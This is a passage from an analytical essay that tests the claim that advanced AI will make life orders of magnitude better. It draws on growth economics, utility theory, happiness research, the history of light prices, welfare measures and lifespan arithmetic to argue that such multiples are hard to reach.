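Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. According to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one is that productivity growth should speed up, but it had been slowing down. Another is that capital owners' share of income should approach 100 percent. Hanson reports that on four of the six tests, the best estimates pointed in the opposite direction from the prediction. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100.

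He published an updated version in 2021, still before ChatGPT. The tests are sensible and worth repeating, but they work as an early warning only if change comes as gradually as in his model. The elasticity describes how well existing machines replace people. If new AI systems could suddenly do tasks that no machine had done before, the elasticity itself would jump, with no sign of it in decades of earlier data.

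### The evidence in late 2026

Economic statistics show nothing like explosive growth. That is weak evidence about the next twenty years, because a small sector can grow extremely fast with little effect on the total. Christiano's reply to Garfinkel gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. If such a sector made up 0.1 percent of the economy and doubled every year, it would at first add only a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. Less than seven years later, it would make up about a tenth of the economy and add about ten points.

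The example assumes that the sector's share keeps rising. Computers have improved by many orders of magnitude, but their prices fell almost as fast as their use spread, so they still account for only a few percent of American output. A sector like that never gets large enough to drive growth in the whole economy.

Forecasts differ enormously. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and machinery, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would profitably take over, about 4.6 percent, by an average cost saving of 14.4 percent. The method is sound for the systems he considered, but both numbers came from studies of early chatbots and similar tools. He also left out any speed-up in research, which is the main reason to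 expect explosive growth, so his figure is best read as a forecast of the economic effect of AI as it was in 2023.

In a newer estimate, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) take powerful AI more seriously but are still cautious. They measured how automation had contributed to growth in the United States and found that machines' productivity at a given task had risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so the gains from automating a task keep growing. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

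Jones and Tonetti then used the same model to simulate the future. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their figures as output 4 percent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. The gain to 2040 averages about four times Acemoglu's annual gain. This is still far from explosive, because in their model weak links hold back the economy long after machines have become excellent at most tasks. Jones and Tonetti's paper is a preliminary draft, and they warn that the numbers may change.

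In their fastest scenario, which assumes that something like Moore's law applies everywhere, growth rises to 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. The same model can produce a barely noticeable gain or the fastest growth in history, depending on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Nobody has yet measured that speed for the AI systems of 2026.

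Even the 13 percent scenario is slow compared with the claim that AI will improve human life by many orders of magnitude. Output would double about every six years and take about 56 years to grow a thousandfold.

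## How to measure a better life, and what wealth adds to it

Even if growth made the average person's income a thousand times what it is now, we could not yet say whether their life would be a thousand times better. We can say how many times heavier one stone is than another because weight has a zero and a unit. The goodness of a life has no agreed zero or unit, so the claim that AI will improve life by many orders of magnitude needs a definition of "better" before anyone can test it.

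### The missing zero

Length has a ratio scale because zero length means no length at all, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one in any unit. Temperature in Celsius does not have a ratio scale, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50.

Expected utility, economists' usual measure of how good someone's prospects are, has an arbitrary zero and unit, like the Celsius scale. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

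Imagine a woman who values her present life just as much as a gamble that gives her a 60 percent chance of the best life she can think of and a 40 percent chance of the worst. If we give the worst life a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, her present life gets 0.6, and the best life looks 1.67 times as good. If we use 100 and 200 instead, her present life gets 160, and the best life looks only 1.25 times as good. Both sets of numbers predict the same choices, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either ratio.

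The theory does let us compare the sizes of improvements. On both sets of numbers, the step from her worst life to her present one is 1.5 times as large as the step from her present life to the best one. But calling one life "a thousand times better" than another compares the lives themselves, which requires a zero point.

The natural zero is a neutral life, one that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. One life is then a thousand times better than another if it is a thousand times as far above neutral. The unit doesn't matter, because it cancels out when we divide one distance by the other.

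How much a life must improve to become a thousand times better depends on where the neutral point lies. A life 10 units above neutral would have to reach 10,000 units, while a life 0.01 units above it would have to reach only 10. The benefit claim is therefore easiest to satisfy for people whose lives are barely worth living. Relief from severe pain could make such a life a thousand times better while leaving it worse than an ordinary life today. Multiples are meaningless for a life exactly at neutral, and multiplying the value of a life below neutral by a thousand would make it a thousand times as bad.

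The neutral point is also hard to define. A person might want to go on living for the sake of their children or some unfinished work, although they would never have chosen to start such a life.

### How much risk of death would you accept?

One way to choose a zero is to let death count as zero. Give your present life from now on a value of 1, and suppose that someone offers you a life worth N. The catch is that you will die, instantly and painlessly, with probability p before you get it. The expected value of the offer is (1 − p)N. If you maximise expected utility, you should accept when this is at least 1, which means when:

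p ≤ 1 − 1/N

| How many times better the new life is | Largest risk of death worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent |
| 10 | 90 percent |
| 1,000 | 99.9 percent |
| 1 million | 99.9999 percent |

Health economists value illnesses with a gamble like this, called the standard gamble. If a patient would accept up to a 20 percent risk of death for a complete cure, economists score the patient's present health at 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. The patient's choice implies that full health is 1.25 times as good as their present health.

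Hardly anyone would take a 99.9 percent risk of death for any life anyone has described. The simplest explanation is that they don't regard the life on offer as a thousand times better than their own, so the claim is false for them. A person who would accept a 50 percent risk but no more considers the new life twice as good as their current one.

Another explanation is that value has an upper bound. If, say, no possible life is more than three times as good for you as your present one, then no offer would be worth more than about a 67 percent risk of dying. We could test for a bound by improving the offer repeatedly and seeing whether the risk you would accept keeps rising or levels off. A bound sounds pessimistic, but without one, some life is so good that you should accept a 99.9999 percent chance of dying tomorrow to get it, which is also strange.

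The test itself could also be wrong, because people may be cautious in a way that expected utility leaves out. The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that a rational person can give extra weight to bad outcomes, for example by squaring the probability of the good one. For N = 1,000, someone who squares the probability should still accept a risk of up to 96.8 percent. To refuse a 50 percent risk, they would have to raise the probability to about the tenth power, which is extraordinary caution.

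There are better objections. You might refuse because you don't believe the offer, or because you can't imagine the new life, much as a dog couldn't imagine enjoying a novel. You might care about people who depend on you, and so count your death as worse than zero. Or you might doubt that the person living the new life would still be you.

We can avoid the risk of death by trading time instead. If each day of the new life is worth a thousand ordinary days, then about fifteen days of it are worth forty more years of your present life. Most people would probably refuse to give up the forty years for the fifteen days too, though that might be because they want to see their children grow up.

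This doesn't prove that a life a thousand times better is impossible. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could say that the new life contains a thousand times as much of it, and that people who refuse the gamble are making a mistake. But they would need a way to measure pleasure that has a zero and a unit and doesn't depend on what people choose, and nobody has one. Until somebody does, the gamble is the best test available, and the claim fails it, judging by what people would refuse.

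### What a thousandfold income is worth

An extra £1,000 a year matters far more to a poor family than to a millionaire, because people buy what they most need first. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. The faster marginal utility falls as income grows, the less a thousandfold rise in income adds to a life.

The most common assumption is that utility rises with the logarithm of income. Every doubling of income then adds the same utility, whether from £10,000 to £20,000 or from £10 million to £20 million. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so it adds about ten times as much utility as one doubling.

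To turn this into "times better", we need to know how far above neutral people already are. Suppose a life on a tenth of your present income would be neutral. You are then 3.3 doublings above neutral. A thousandfold rise in income would put you 13.3 doublings above neutral, which is four times as far above it as you are now.

Some economists use a more curved function, in which utility is −1/c, where c is consumption. If you start at c = 1, your utility is −1. Doubling your consumption raises it to −½, and it approaches 0 as consumption grows without limit. The first doubling gives you half of all the utility that more consumption can ever add, the second gives a quarter, and after ten doublings you have 99.9 percent of it. We can add whatever constant makes a neutral life score zero, so the negative numbers don't mean that life is bad.

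| Income at which life would be neutral | Value after a thousandfold rise, logarithmic utility | Value after a thousandfold rise, −1/c |
|---|---|---|
| Half of present income | 11 times | 2 times |
| A tenth | 4 times | 1.11 times |
| A hundredth | 2.5 times | 1.01 times |
| A thousandth | 2 times | 1.001 times |

The table shows that the better a person's life already is, relative to the neutral point, the smaller the factor by which more money can improve it. With logarithmic utility, a thousandfold rise in income makes life a thousand times better only for someone whose income is within 0.7 percent of the neutral point.

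In both functions, extra income changes only how much people can buy. A thousandfold rise in income might also bring goods that don't exist yet, and the history of technology is a better guide to what those would add to people's lives.

### Whether richer people are happier

Surveys give some evidence of how well-being varies with income. Kahneman and Deaton (2010) found that each doubling of national income goes with a similar rise in how people rate their lives, in rich countries as well as poor ones. But when Americans reported how they had felt the previous day, happiness rose with income and then levelled off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Newspapers turned this into the rule that money stops buying happiness at $75,000.

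The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth tested the rule by asking people how they felt at random moments, instead of relying on their memories. In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), he analysed about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Wellbeing rose with the logarithm of income, with no plateau at $75,000.

The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as a third party. They found the plateau only among the least happy 20 percent (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*). According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, happiness in that group stops rising at an income of about $100,000. Among people in the middle of the happiness range, it keeps rising steadily with the logarithm of income, and among the happiest people it rises faster above $100,000.

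The original survey missed this because it used yes-or-no questions. Someone who already answers "yes" to feeling happy can't give a higher answer after a pay rise, so such questions mostly detect changes among unhappy people.

In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth extended the comparison to the very rich and found them substantially happier than people on lower incomes. His two wealthy samples had 49 and 2,129 people, so the upward trend is more certain than its exact shape. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, he argued that the continued rise is evidence against the worry that people are pursuing things that don't make them happy.

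These results fit logarithmic utility much better than −1/c, under which each doubling should add only half as much as the last. But the effect is small. Killingsworth and colleagues report that median happiness differs by about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, which is roughly four doublings at a little over a point each. Nobody can know whether this trend would continue for ten more doublings, but if it did, that thousandfold rise in income would add about 12 points.

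A scale that ends at 100 can't record a thousandfold improvement for somebody who starts at 65. People may also use the scale to compare themselves with others they know, in which case they would give the same answers in a world where everybody was much happier.

We also can't learn what happens when everyone gets richer by comparing rich and poor people. The economist Richard Easterlin pointed out in 1974 that although richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. If people mainly care about having more than their neighbours, making everyone a thousand times richer would leave them no happier than before. They might also get used to the extra wealth.

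Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied, by about as much as comparisons within countries would predict, and that satisfaction had usually risen where economies grew. Easterlin answered that they had mistaken short recoveries for long-run trends. The United States remains his best example, because average happiness there has hardly changed since the early 1970s, while income per person has more than doubled.

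The dispute matters a great deal for economic policy but less for the claim that AI will improve life by many orders of magnitude. A thousandfold rise in everyone's income, which is about ten doublings, might add almost nothing to happiness if Easterlin is right, or a modest amount per doubling if his critics are right.

### The price of light

Artificial light is one good that has become cheaper by several orders of magnitude. In the 1990s William Nordhaus, the economist who later devised tests for an approaching singularity, wanted to measure the price of light itself instead of the price of candles or lamps. He burned 9 kilograms of wood at home and recorded the glow with a light meter, then did the same with a Roman oil lamp filled with sesame oil.

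The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* reports economist William Nordhaus's finding that sixty hours spent gathering and chopping wood would produce 1,000 lumen-hours of light, about as much as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By the early 1990s, sixty hours of work would pay for 52 years of light from such a bulb.

Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives Nordhaus's estimates for the years between:

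| Period | Work needed to get 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Prehistoric times | 58 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | 13 minutes |
| 1992 | 0.4 seconds |

The labour price of light fell by a factor of about 45,000 between 1800 and 1992, and has fallen by a factor of nearly 500,000 since prehistoric times. In an interview broadcast by the American radio station WFDD, Nordhaus called the story "economic history in a nutshell" and said that progress was very modest from Babylonian times until about 1800.

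The price of light fell less in money than in working time, because wages also rose. According to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, the price of a million lumen-hours in Britain fell from about £34,000 in the 1300s to £2.15 in 2023 (both in 2000 prices), a 16,000-fold decline.

People responded by using far more light. *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006), by Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, reports that by 2000 the average person in Britain used 6,500 times as much light as in 1800, while income per person had risen only 15-fold. That is an increase of nearly four orders of magnitude in something people value. The extra light let them read, work and meet their friends after dark, and it made the streets safer. But nobody would say it made their lives 6,500 times better, or even ten times better.

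In *Consumer Surplus from Energy Transitions*, Fouquet (2017) estimated the value of lighting in Britain using consumer surplus, which is the most that people would be willing to pay for something minus what they actually pay. To estimate willingness to pay, he used what people had paid for small amounts of light when it was expensive, adjusted for rising incomes. The surplus was about 1 percent of GDP in 1800, 10 percent in 1900 and 13 percent in 1950. It then declined, although light kept getting cheaper.

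This is because most of the value comes from the first units that people use. Fouquet calculates that the first 10 percent of the distance an average person travels provides 80 percent of the surplus from transport, and he finds similar ratios for light. A lamp that lets you read in the evening is worth far more than the fortieth bulb in the house. His method assumes that people's tastes stayed much the same for two centuries. He admits this is a strong assumption, but even a large error would still leave the benefit orders of magnitude smaller than the increase in light.

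Nordhaus, by contrast, thought the history of light showed that official statistics had missed most of the gain. *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) explains that the price of light appears to have risen three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992 if we track the prices of the things people bought to make light, as a statistician calculating GDP would. In fact, the price per lumen-hour plummeted. If a new lamp costs the same as the old one and gives ten times as much light, the price of light has fallen by 90 percent, but a statistician who tracks the price of lamps records no change.

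In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) estimates that traditional price indexes understated the growth in the output of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. If statisticians made similar mistakes about other goods, real incomes have grown much more than the official figures suggest. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey (2009) estimates that British income per person has risen about 16-fold since the eighteenth century. She finds Nordhaus's arguments persuasive, and they imply that the true rise was larger.

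Nordhaus is surely right about the direction of the error, but its size for the whole economy is less certain because people spent so little on light. Fouquet puts this spending at around 2 percent of GDP in the nineteenth century and less than 1 percent since the 1950s. If we weight each price by its share of spending, a thousandfold error in the price of a good with a 2 percent share means that real income is about 15 percent higher than we thought. The error in total income could be very large only if statisticians had mismeasured the prices of most of what people buy, and it is hard to see how they could have been off by a factor of a thousand for bread or haircuts.

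The argument also supports the benefit claim less than it seems to. Suppose statisticians missed so much growth that British incomes have really risen a thousandfold since 1800. Life in Britain is much better than it was then, and most people would refuse to go back. But if they wouldn't accept a 99.9 percent risk of death to avoid going back, then by their own choice a thousandfold rise in income has not made life a thousand times better. The more growth statisticians missed, the less each doubling of income must have improved people's lives.

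### Rothschild's infection

The best reply to this arithmetic is that growth gives people new things as well as more of the same. In 1836 the banker Nathan Rothschild, possibly the richest man in the world, travelled to Frankfurt for his son's wedding and developed an abscess. The infection spread, the best doctors in Europe couldn't stop it, and he died at 58. A course of antibiotics that costs a few pounds might cure him today.

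No income in 1836 could buy that treatment, so Rothschild would have died even if he had been a thousand times richer. This is a weakness in the calculations with −1/c. The ceiling they set on what money can do applies only to the goods on sale at the time, and new inventions can raise it. A utility curve based on what people buy today therefore can't rule out large gains from goods that nobody has thought of.

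The case also shows that an ordinary person can be better off in some ways than the richest person of an earlier age. Suppose you had no preference between living on an average income today and living Rothschild's life in 1836. His income was thousands of times the average for his day, so you would be thousands of times richer than an average person of 1836, in the sense that they would have needed that much more money to live as well as you do. Official figures show a far smaller increase.

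That is the most favourable result for the benefit claim so far, but it concerns only money. Rothschild had thousands of times as much money as his clerks, but it would be very odd to say that his life was thousands of times better. He had finer food, a bigger house and probably too much influence over governments, but his basic needs were the same as theirs.

On his deathbed, he might have given his whole fortune for antibiotics, which would make the treatment worth millions of pounds, but that sum partly reflects how rich he was. Antibiotics were unavailable at any price then and cost a few pounds now. If they had let him live to 78, he would have gained twenty years. That would have been a wonderful gain, but it would have made his life only about a third longer, which is nowhere near an order of magnitude.

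Rothschild is also a hand-picked example. Most people never get an infection that would have killed them without antibiotics, so the average gain is much smaller than his would have been. To support the benefit claim, the new goods would have to do far more for nearly everyone than antibiotics did for the people they saved.

### Consumption, leisure, inequality and lifespan in one number

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, offer a measure of welfare that includes more than income. They imagine a person, named Rawls after the philosopher John Rawls, who has to live a whole life in a given country without knowing who he will be. He might be rich or poor, overworked or idle, and he might die young. They measure welfare in France, for example, by the share of American consumption that would make a random life in the United States as attractive to him as a random life in France.

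In the simplest version of their model, the value of a life is:

life expectancy × (u + ln c + v − σ²/2)

Here c is average consumption, and taking its logarithm means each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The leisure term, v, falls as people work longer hours. The spread of consumption between people, σ, lowers the total because a loss hurts a poor person more than the same gain helps a rich one. The constant u sets how good it is to be alive at all, and multiplying by life expectancy accounts for how long people live.

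French consumption per person was 60 percent of the American level. But the French lived to about 80, compared with 77 for Americans, worked 535 hours a year per person (counting children and retired people) compared with 877, and shared consumption more equally. Longer lives, more leisure and lower inequality each added roughly ten percentage points, which brought French welfare to 92 percent of the American level.

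Poor countries usually have lower welfare than their incomes suggest, mainly because people there die younger. In Russia, where life expectancy was 67, early death alone cut welfare by about 40 percent.

The same method can compare a country with its own past. In seven countries with suitable surveys, welfare grew by an average of 3.1 percent a year and income by 2.1 percent between the 1980s and the mid-2000s. Rising life expectancy explains the whole difference. In the United States, it added about 0.9 percentage points to annual welfare growth, while longer working hours and rising inequality subtracted about 0.4.

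At 2.1 percent annual growth, a thousandfold rise takes about 332 years. An extra percentage point cuts that to about 226. So GDP does understate past progress, but not by several orders of magnitude.

The measure also gives "a thousand times better" an exact meaning, because consumption has a true zero. It can mean a life as good as one with a thousand times the consumption. But this is a multiple of consumption, not of how good life is, and it can depend heavily on how lost years of life are valued. Using the same facts about both countries, Jones and Klenow find that welfare in the United States is 106 times as high as in Malawi if they value those years at Malawi's standard of living, and 796 times as high if they value them at the American one.

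We can use their constant, u, to calculate how much better life itself would be. The model uses u to weigh extra years of life against extra consumption. They choose its value so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million, in line with studies of how much money people want in return for accepting small risks of death. With average American consumption set to 1, this makes u equal to 5.

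Their choice also sets a neutral point, the level of consumption at which a year of life has no value. If we ignore work and inequality, this is where ln c is −5, or about 1/148 of average American consumption. A thousandfold rise from the American average increases the value of a year from 5 to 11.9, making life about 2.4 times as good. To make life a thousand times as good through consumption alone, consumption would have to rise by about 2,169 orders of magnitude.

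Even 2.4 may be too high, because by the gamble test it implies that an average American should accept a 58 percent risk of immediate death for a thousandfold rise in consumption, and few would. If we keep the same value for a year of life but use −1/c, the thousandfold rise makes life only 1.2 times as good, and the largest risk worth taking falls to about 17 percent. Jones and Klenow try a function of this kind as a check on their results, but they have to modify it because otherwise Rawls would prefer death to living in a country as poor as Malawi.

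They acknowledge that their measure gives everyone the same preferences, ignores political freedom, public safety and the natural environment, and counts years of life without considering how healthy they are. A drug that ended chronic pain without lengthening anyone's life would therefore not directly raise measured welfare.

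## Longer lives, better experience and more minds

Even a thousandfold rise in income probably wouldn't make an average life three times as good, but that estimate is for people who live as long and feel much the same as they do now. Advanced AI might change both. It might also bring enormous numbers of new minds into existence, which could raise the total amount of good in the world even if no single life got better.

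### Curing diseases and stopping ageing

Demographers usually estimate that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to the average life, even though cancer causes about a fifth of deaths in the United States. Most people who get cancer are old, and an old person who escapes it will soon face heart disease, a stroke or dementia.

Rough arithmetic gives a similar answer. The figures in *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) imply that an American's yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years after the age of 40. Removing a fifth of that risk is therefore like being about 2.6 years younger. Even halving the risk at every age would add only about eight years of life.

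Stopping ageing would do far more, because the risk of dying would no longer double with age. If the yearly chance of dying stays at h as people get older, they live another 1/h years on average. With a yearly risk of 1 in 100, that is 100 years.

Ten-year-olds have a very low risk of dying. Arias and colleagues calculate that at 2024 death rates, 99,282 of every 100,000 newborn Americans would reach age 10 and 99,202 would reach 15. That is 80 deaths in five years, or a yearly risk of about 0.016 percent. Someone whose risk stayed at that level would live another 6,200 years on average.

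The table applies the same method to other ages, using the average risk over the next five years.

| Age at which ageing stops | Yearly risk of death | Average years left | Average years left now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.016 percent | about 6,200 | 69.5 |
| 20 | 0.083 percent | about 1,200 | 59.7 |
| 40 | 0.24 percent | about 410 | 41.0 |
| 65 | 1.5 percent | about 67 | 19.7 |

A drug that only stopped ageing would give a 65-year-old about 67 more years instead of 20. To live thousands more, they would also need medicine that made them young again.

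The 6,200-year average is also sensitive to small added risks, because the original risk is so low. Ten-year-olds avoid some of the risks adults face, since they don't drive or go to work and adults watch over them. If we add a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that a war or other disaster kills everyone, the average falls to about 860 years.

To live a thousand times as long as today's average of 79 years, people would need a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 79,000, a thirteenth of a ten-year-old's risk today. So ending ageing could plausibly make lives ten or even close to a hundred times as long, but a thousandfold increase would also require ending nearly all accidents and violence.

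### What the extra centuries are worth

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a more cautious figure. Bostrom supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which he puts at about 0.07 percent a year. They would then have about 1,400 years left on average, 35 times as many as now.

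Bostrom asks how large a risk of immediate death for everyone would be worth taking to raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If x is the risk, life expectancy rises when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

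Very few people would accept a 97 percent chance of dying tomorrow in exchange for a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years. By the gamble test, they don't regard the longer life as 35 times as good, perhaps because they care less about years in the distant future. Bostrom also considers counting each year 3 percent less than the one before. On his assumptions about death rates, the longer life is then worth about 1.8 times as much as the shorter one, and the largest risk of death worth taking falls to about 44 percent.

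A LessWrong commenter complains that the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is technically correct but assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply is that the paper deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist, and that its author wouldn't endorse this view all things considered. The complaint is a fair warning about policy, but the interests of existing people are the right place to start for someone who wants to know how much better their own life could be.

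### Amodei's compressed century

Nobody knows how to stop ageing. Amodei argues in detail that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He starts from the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most of them are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

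He has several reasons for this. The same few scientists often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI systems could work on many of them at once.

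The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because cheap genome sequencing also arrived during those 25 years and helped biologists work out what the system was for. The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. If the big discoveries drive half of all progress and come ten times as fast while the other half stays the same, overall progress is only 5.5 times as fast. Amodei thinks the other half mostly follows from the big discoveries, but he bases this on his judgement as a former biologist, not on measurement.

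He accepts that intelligence can't remove every delay. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, biological data is often poor, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. So he is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, although he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years.

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he imagines a million AI systems slightly smarter than the smartest humans but gives no reason why they would stay at that level for a decade. Amodei expects AI to keep improving, but he thinks extra intelligence will matter less and less when experiments are the main source of delay. That seems right for medicine, because even a much smarter scientist has to wait for mice to age during an experiment.

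Clinical trials are another delay. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months because the vaccines clearly worked. But the vaccine trials also finished quickly because they took place during a pandemic, when many volunteers caught the disease within weeks, whereas ageing takes decades.

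Suppose a company gives a drug for ageing to 10,000 Americans in their early seventies and a placebo to another 10,000. At ordinary death rates, about 210 people in the placebo group would die within a year. If the drug cut the risk of death by 30 percent, about 150 would die in the drug group. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, so a trial of this size could detect the drug's effect within a year. But a 30 percent cut in risk would add only about four years of life, and no short trial could show that a drug lets people live to the age of 150.

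Amodei forecasts lifespans of 150 years. He points out that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling in a "compressed" twenty-first century would continue the trend. He acknowledges that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. Old people gained much less. An American aged 65 could expect to live about 12 more years in 1900 and 19.7 in 2024, and extending that trend for another century doesn't bring anyone close to 150.

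His other evidence is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that biology allows such a long life, though people can't simply copy them. Amodei also admits that we might double the human lifespan within the decade without knowing it, because nobody would have lived that long yet.

Even if all of this comes true, doubling the length of a life falls far short of making it a thousand times better. The largest gains might come from curing most mental illness, which he forecasts AI will help to do. For someone whose depression makes life barely worth living, a cure could be worth far more than an extra seventy years.

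### Drugs designed with AI

Human trials of drugs that AI helped to find had produced mixed results by the end of 2025. The most encouraging results were for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, on average, while those on the placebo lost about 20 millilitres. However, the trial was small and short, and it mainly tested safety.

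In 2025 the company Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, which it had used its AI platform to pick out, because longer-term results didn't confirm the early signs of benefit. In a 2024 review, Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed first-stage trials, which mainly test safety. Of these, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. But only 4 of the 10 that had completed second-stage trials, which test whether a drug works, had succeeded, close to the usual rate.

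These numbers are too small to settle much, but they suggest that AI was getting better at designing safe molecules without yet getting better at predicting which ones would cure people. The time saved was also limited. Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug, but about three years after the first human volunteers took it, the company had results from only those 71 patients. Clark's claim in Bangkok that AI had helped to design new drugs in 2026 was about the part of the process that AI speeds up most.

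### Kurzweil's escape velocity

Kurzweil expects much more, and sooner. According to the critical chapter about him, he said in 2024 that people would reach longevity "escape velocity" by 2029, after which anyone who looked after their health would gain at least a year of life expectancy for every year they lived. He answered "Absolutely" when asked whether anyone in the audience that day would live for 500 years.

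Escape velocity requires steady gains among people who are already old, so the 0.6-year rise in American life expectancy between 2023 and 2024, from 78.4 to 79.0, does not mean the country is more than halfway there. Arias and colleagues attribute 45 percent of the improvement to fewer deaths from accidental injuries, and only 6.5 percent to fewer deaths from cancer. Life expectancy in 2024 was also about the same as in 2014, and an American who reaches 100 can still expect only another 2.2 years.

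In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own forecasts as 86 percent accurate, though some independent estimates are much lower. His forecasts about machines have been more accurate than his forecasts about human biology. He was right about chess, and in 1999 he correctly predicted that military drones would be common by 2009, but the rejuvenation he expected by 2024 didn't happen. The predicted date for escape velocity hasn't passed yet, but death rates show no sign that people are about to reach it.

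### How good an hour can be

Advanced technology might make each hour of life better instead of making lives longer. Amodei points out that many people have had extraordinary moments of love, beauty, insight or peace, and he thinks such moments could fill much more of our lives.

That would be a great improvement, but a limited one. If your best moments are ten times as far above neutral as an ordinary hour, a life made up entirely of such moments would be ten times as good, hour for hour. It could be a thousand times as good only if your best moments are a thousand times as good as your ordinary hours, or if technology creates experiences far better than any that people have had.

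In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the philosopher David Pearce proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering. People would live on what he calls "gradients of bliss". Their moods would still rise and fall, so a drop could signal that something was wrong, but even their worst moods would be wonderful. He expects everyday experience to become orders of magnitude richer than today's best moments.

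Bostrom goes further in *Letter from Utopia* (2008), in which a blissfully happy future being writes to a present-day human. The being says that if the distance between the bottom and top of human experience is eight kilometres, its own home is a climb of a million light years. Taken literally, that is a factor of about 10<sup>18</sup>. Bostrom is writing poetically and doesn't claim to have measured anything, but neither he nor Pearce offers a unit that would let anyone check such a claim.

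Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that pleasure could exceed its present range. An animal can lose all its chances of having offspring in a few seconds in a fire, but it can rarely improve them much in so short a time. No single meal, for example, matters nearly as much. Evolution would therefore have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers could in principle build minds whose pleasures were as good as the worst torture is bad.

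The size of this factor depends on how we weigh pleasure against pain. If someone would need a hundred minutes of the greatest pleasure they have known to make up for one minute of the worst torture, then a pleasure that could offset that torture minute for minute would be a hundred times better than any they have known. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that bliss even further outside human experience might be possible, but the argument from evolution doesn't show this.

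A person's ordinary level of happiness can be unusually high. In 2019, doctors described a Scottish woman, Jo Cameron, who has a rare genetic mutation and feels almost no pain. She scored zero on tests for anxiety and depression. She is also forgetful, and has sometimes realized she was burning herself only when she smelled the burn. Her case supports the modest part of Pearce's proposal, since a small genetic change seems to have removed a lot of suffering. But she doesn't seem to enjoy states that nobody else can reach, and her burns show why pain evolved.

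### Adaptation, boredom and purpose

People often get used to good things. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 lottery winners rated their happiness at 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 5, while people who hadn't won rated theirs at 3.8. The sample was tiny, and a later study of Swedish winners found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, though by far less than tenfold.

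Such studies do little to refute Pearce, because he wants to change the part of the brain that does the adapting. People born with a high baseline mood don't seem to get tired of it. The studies are much stronger evidence against the idea that robots and bigger houses will make people ecstatic.

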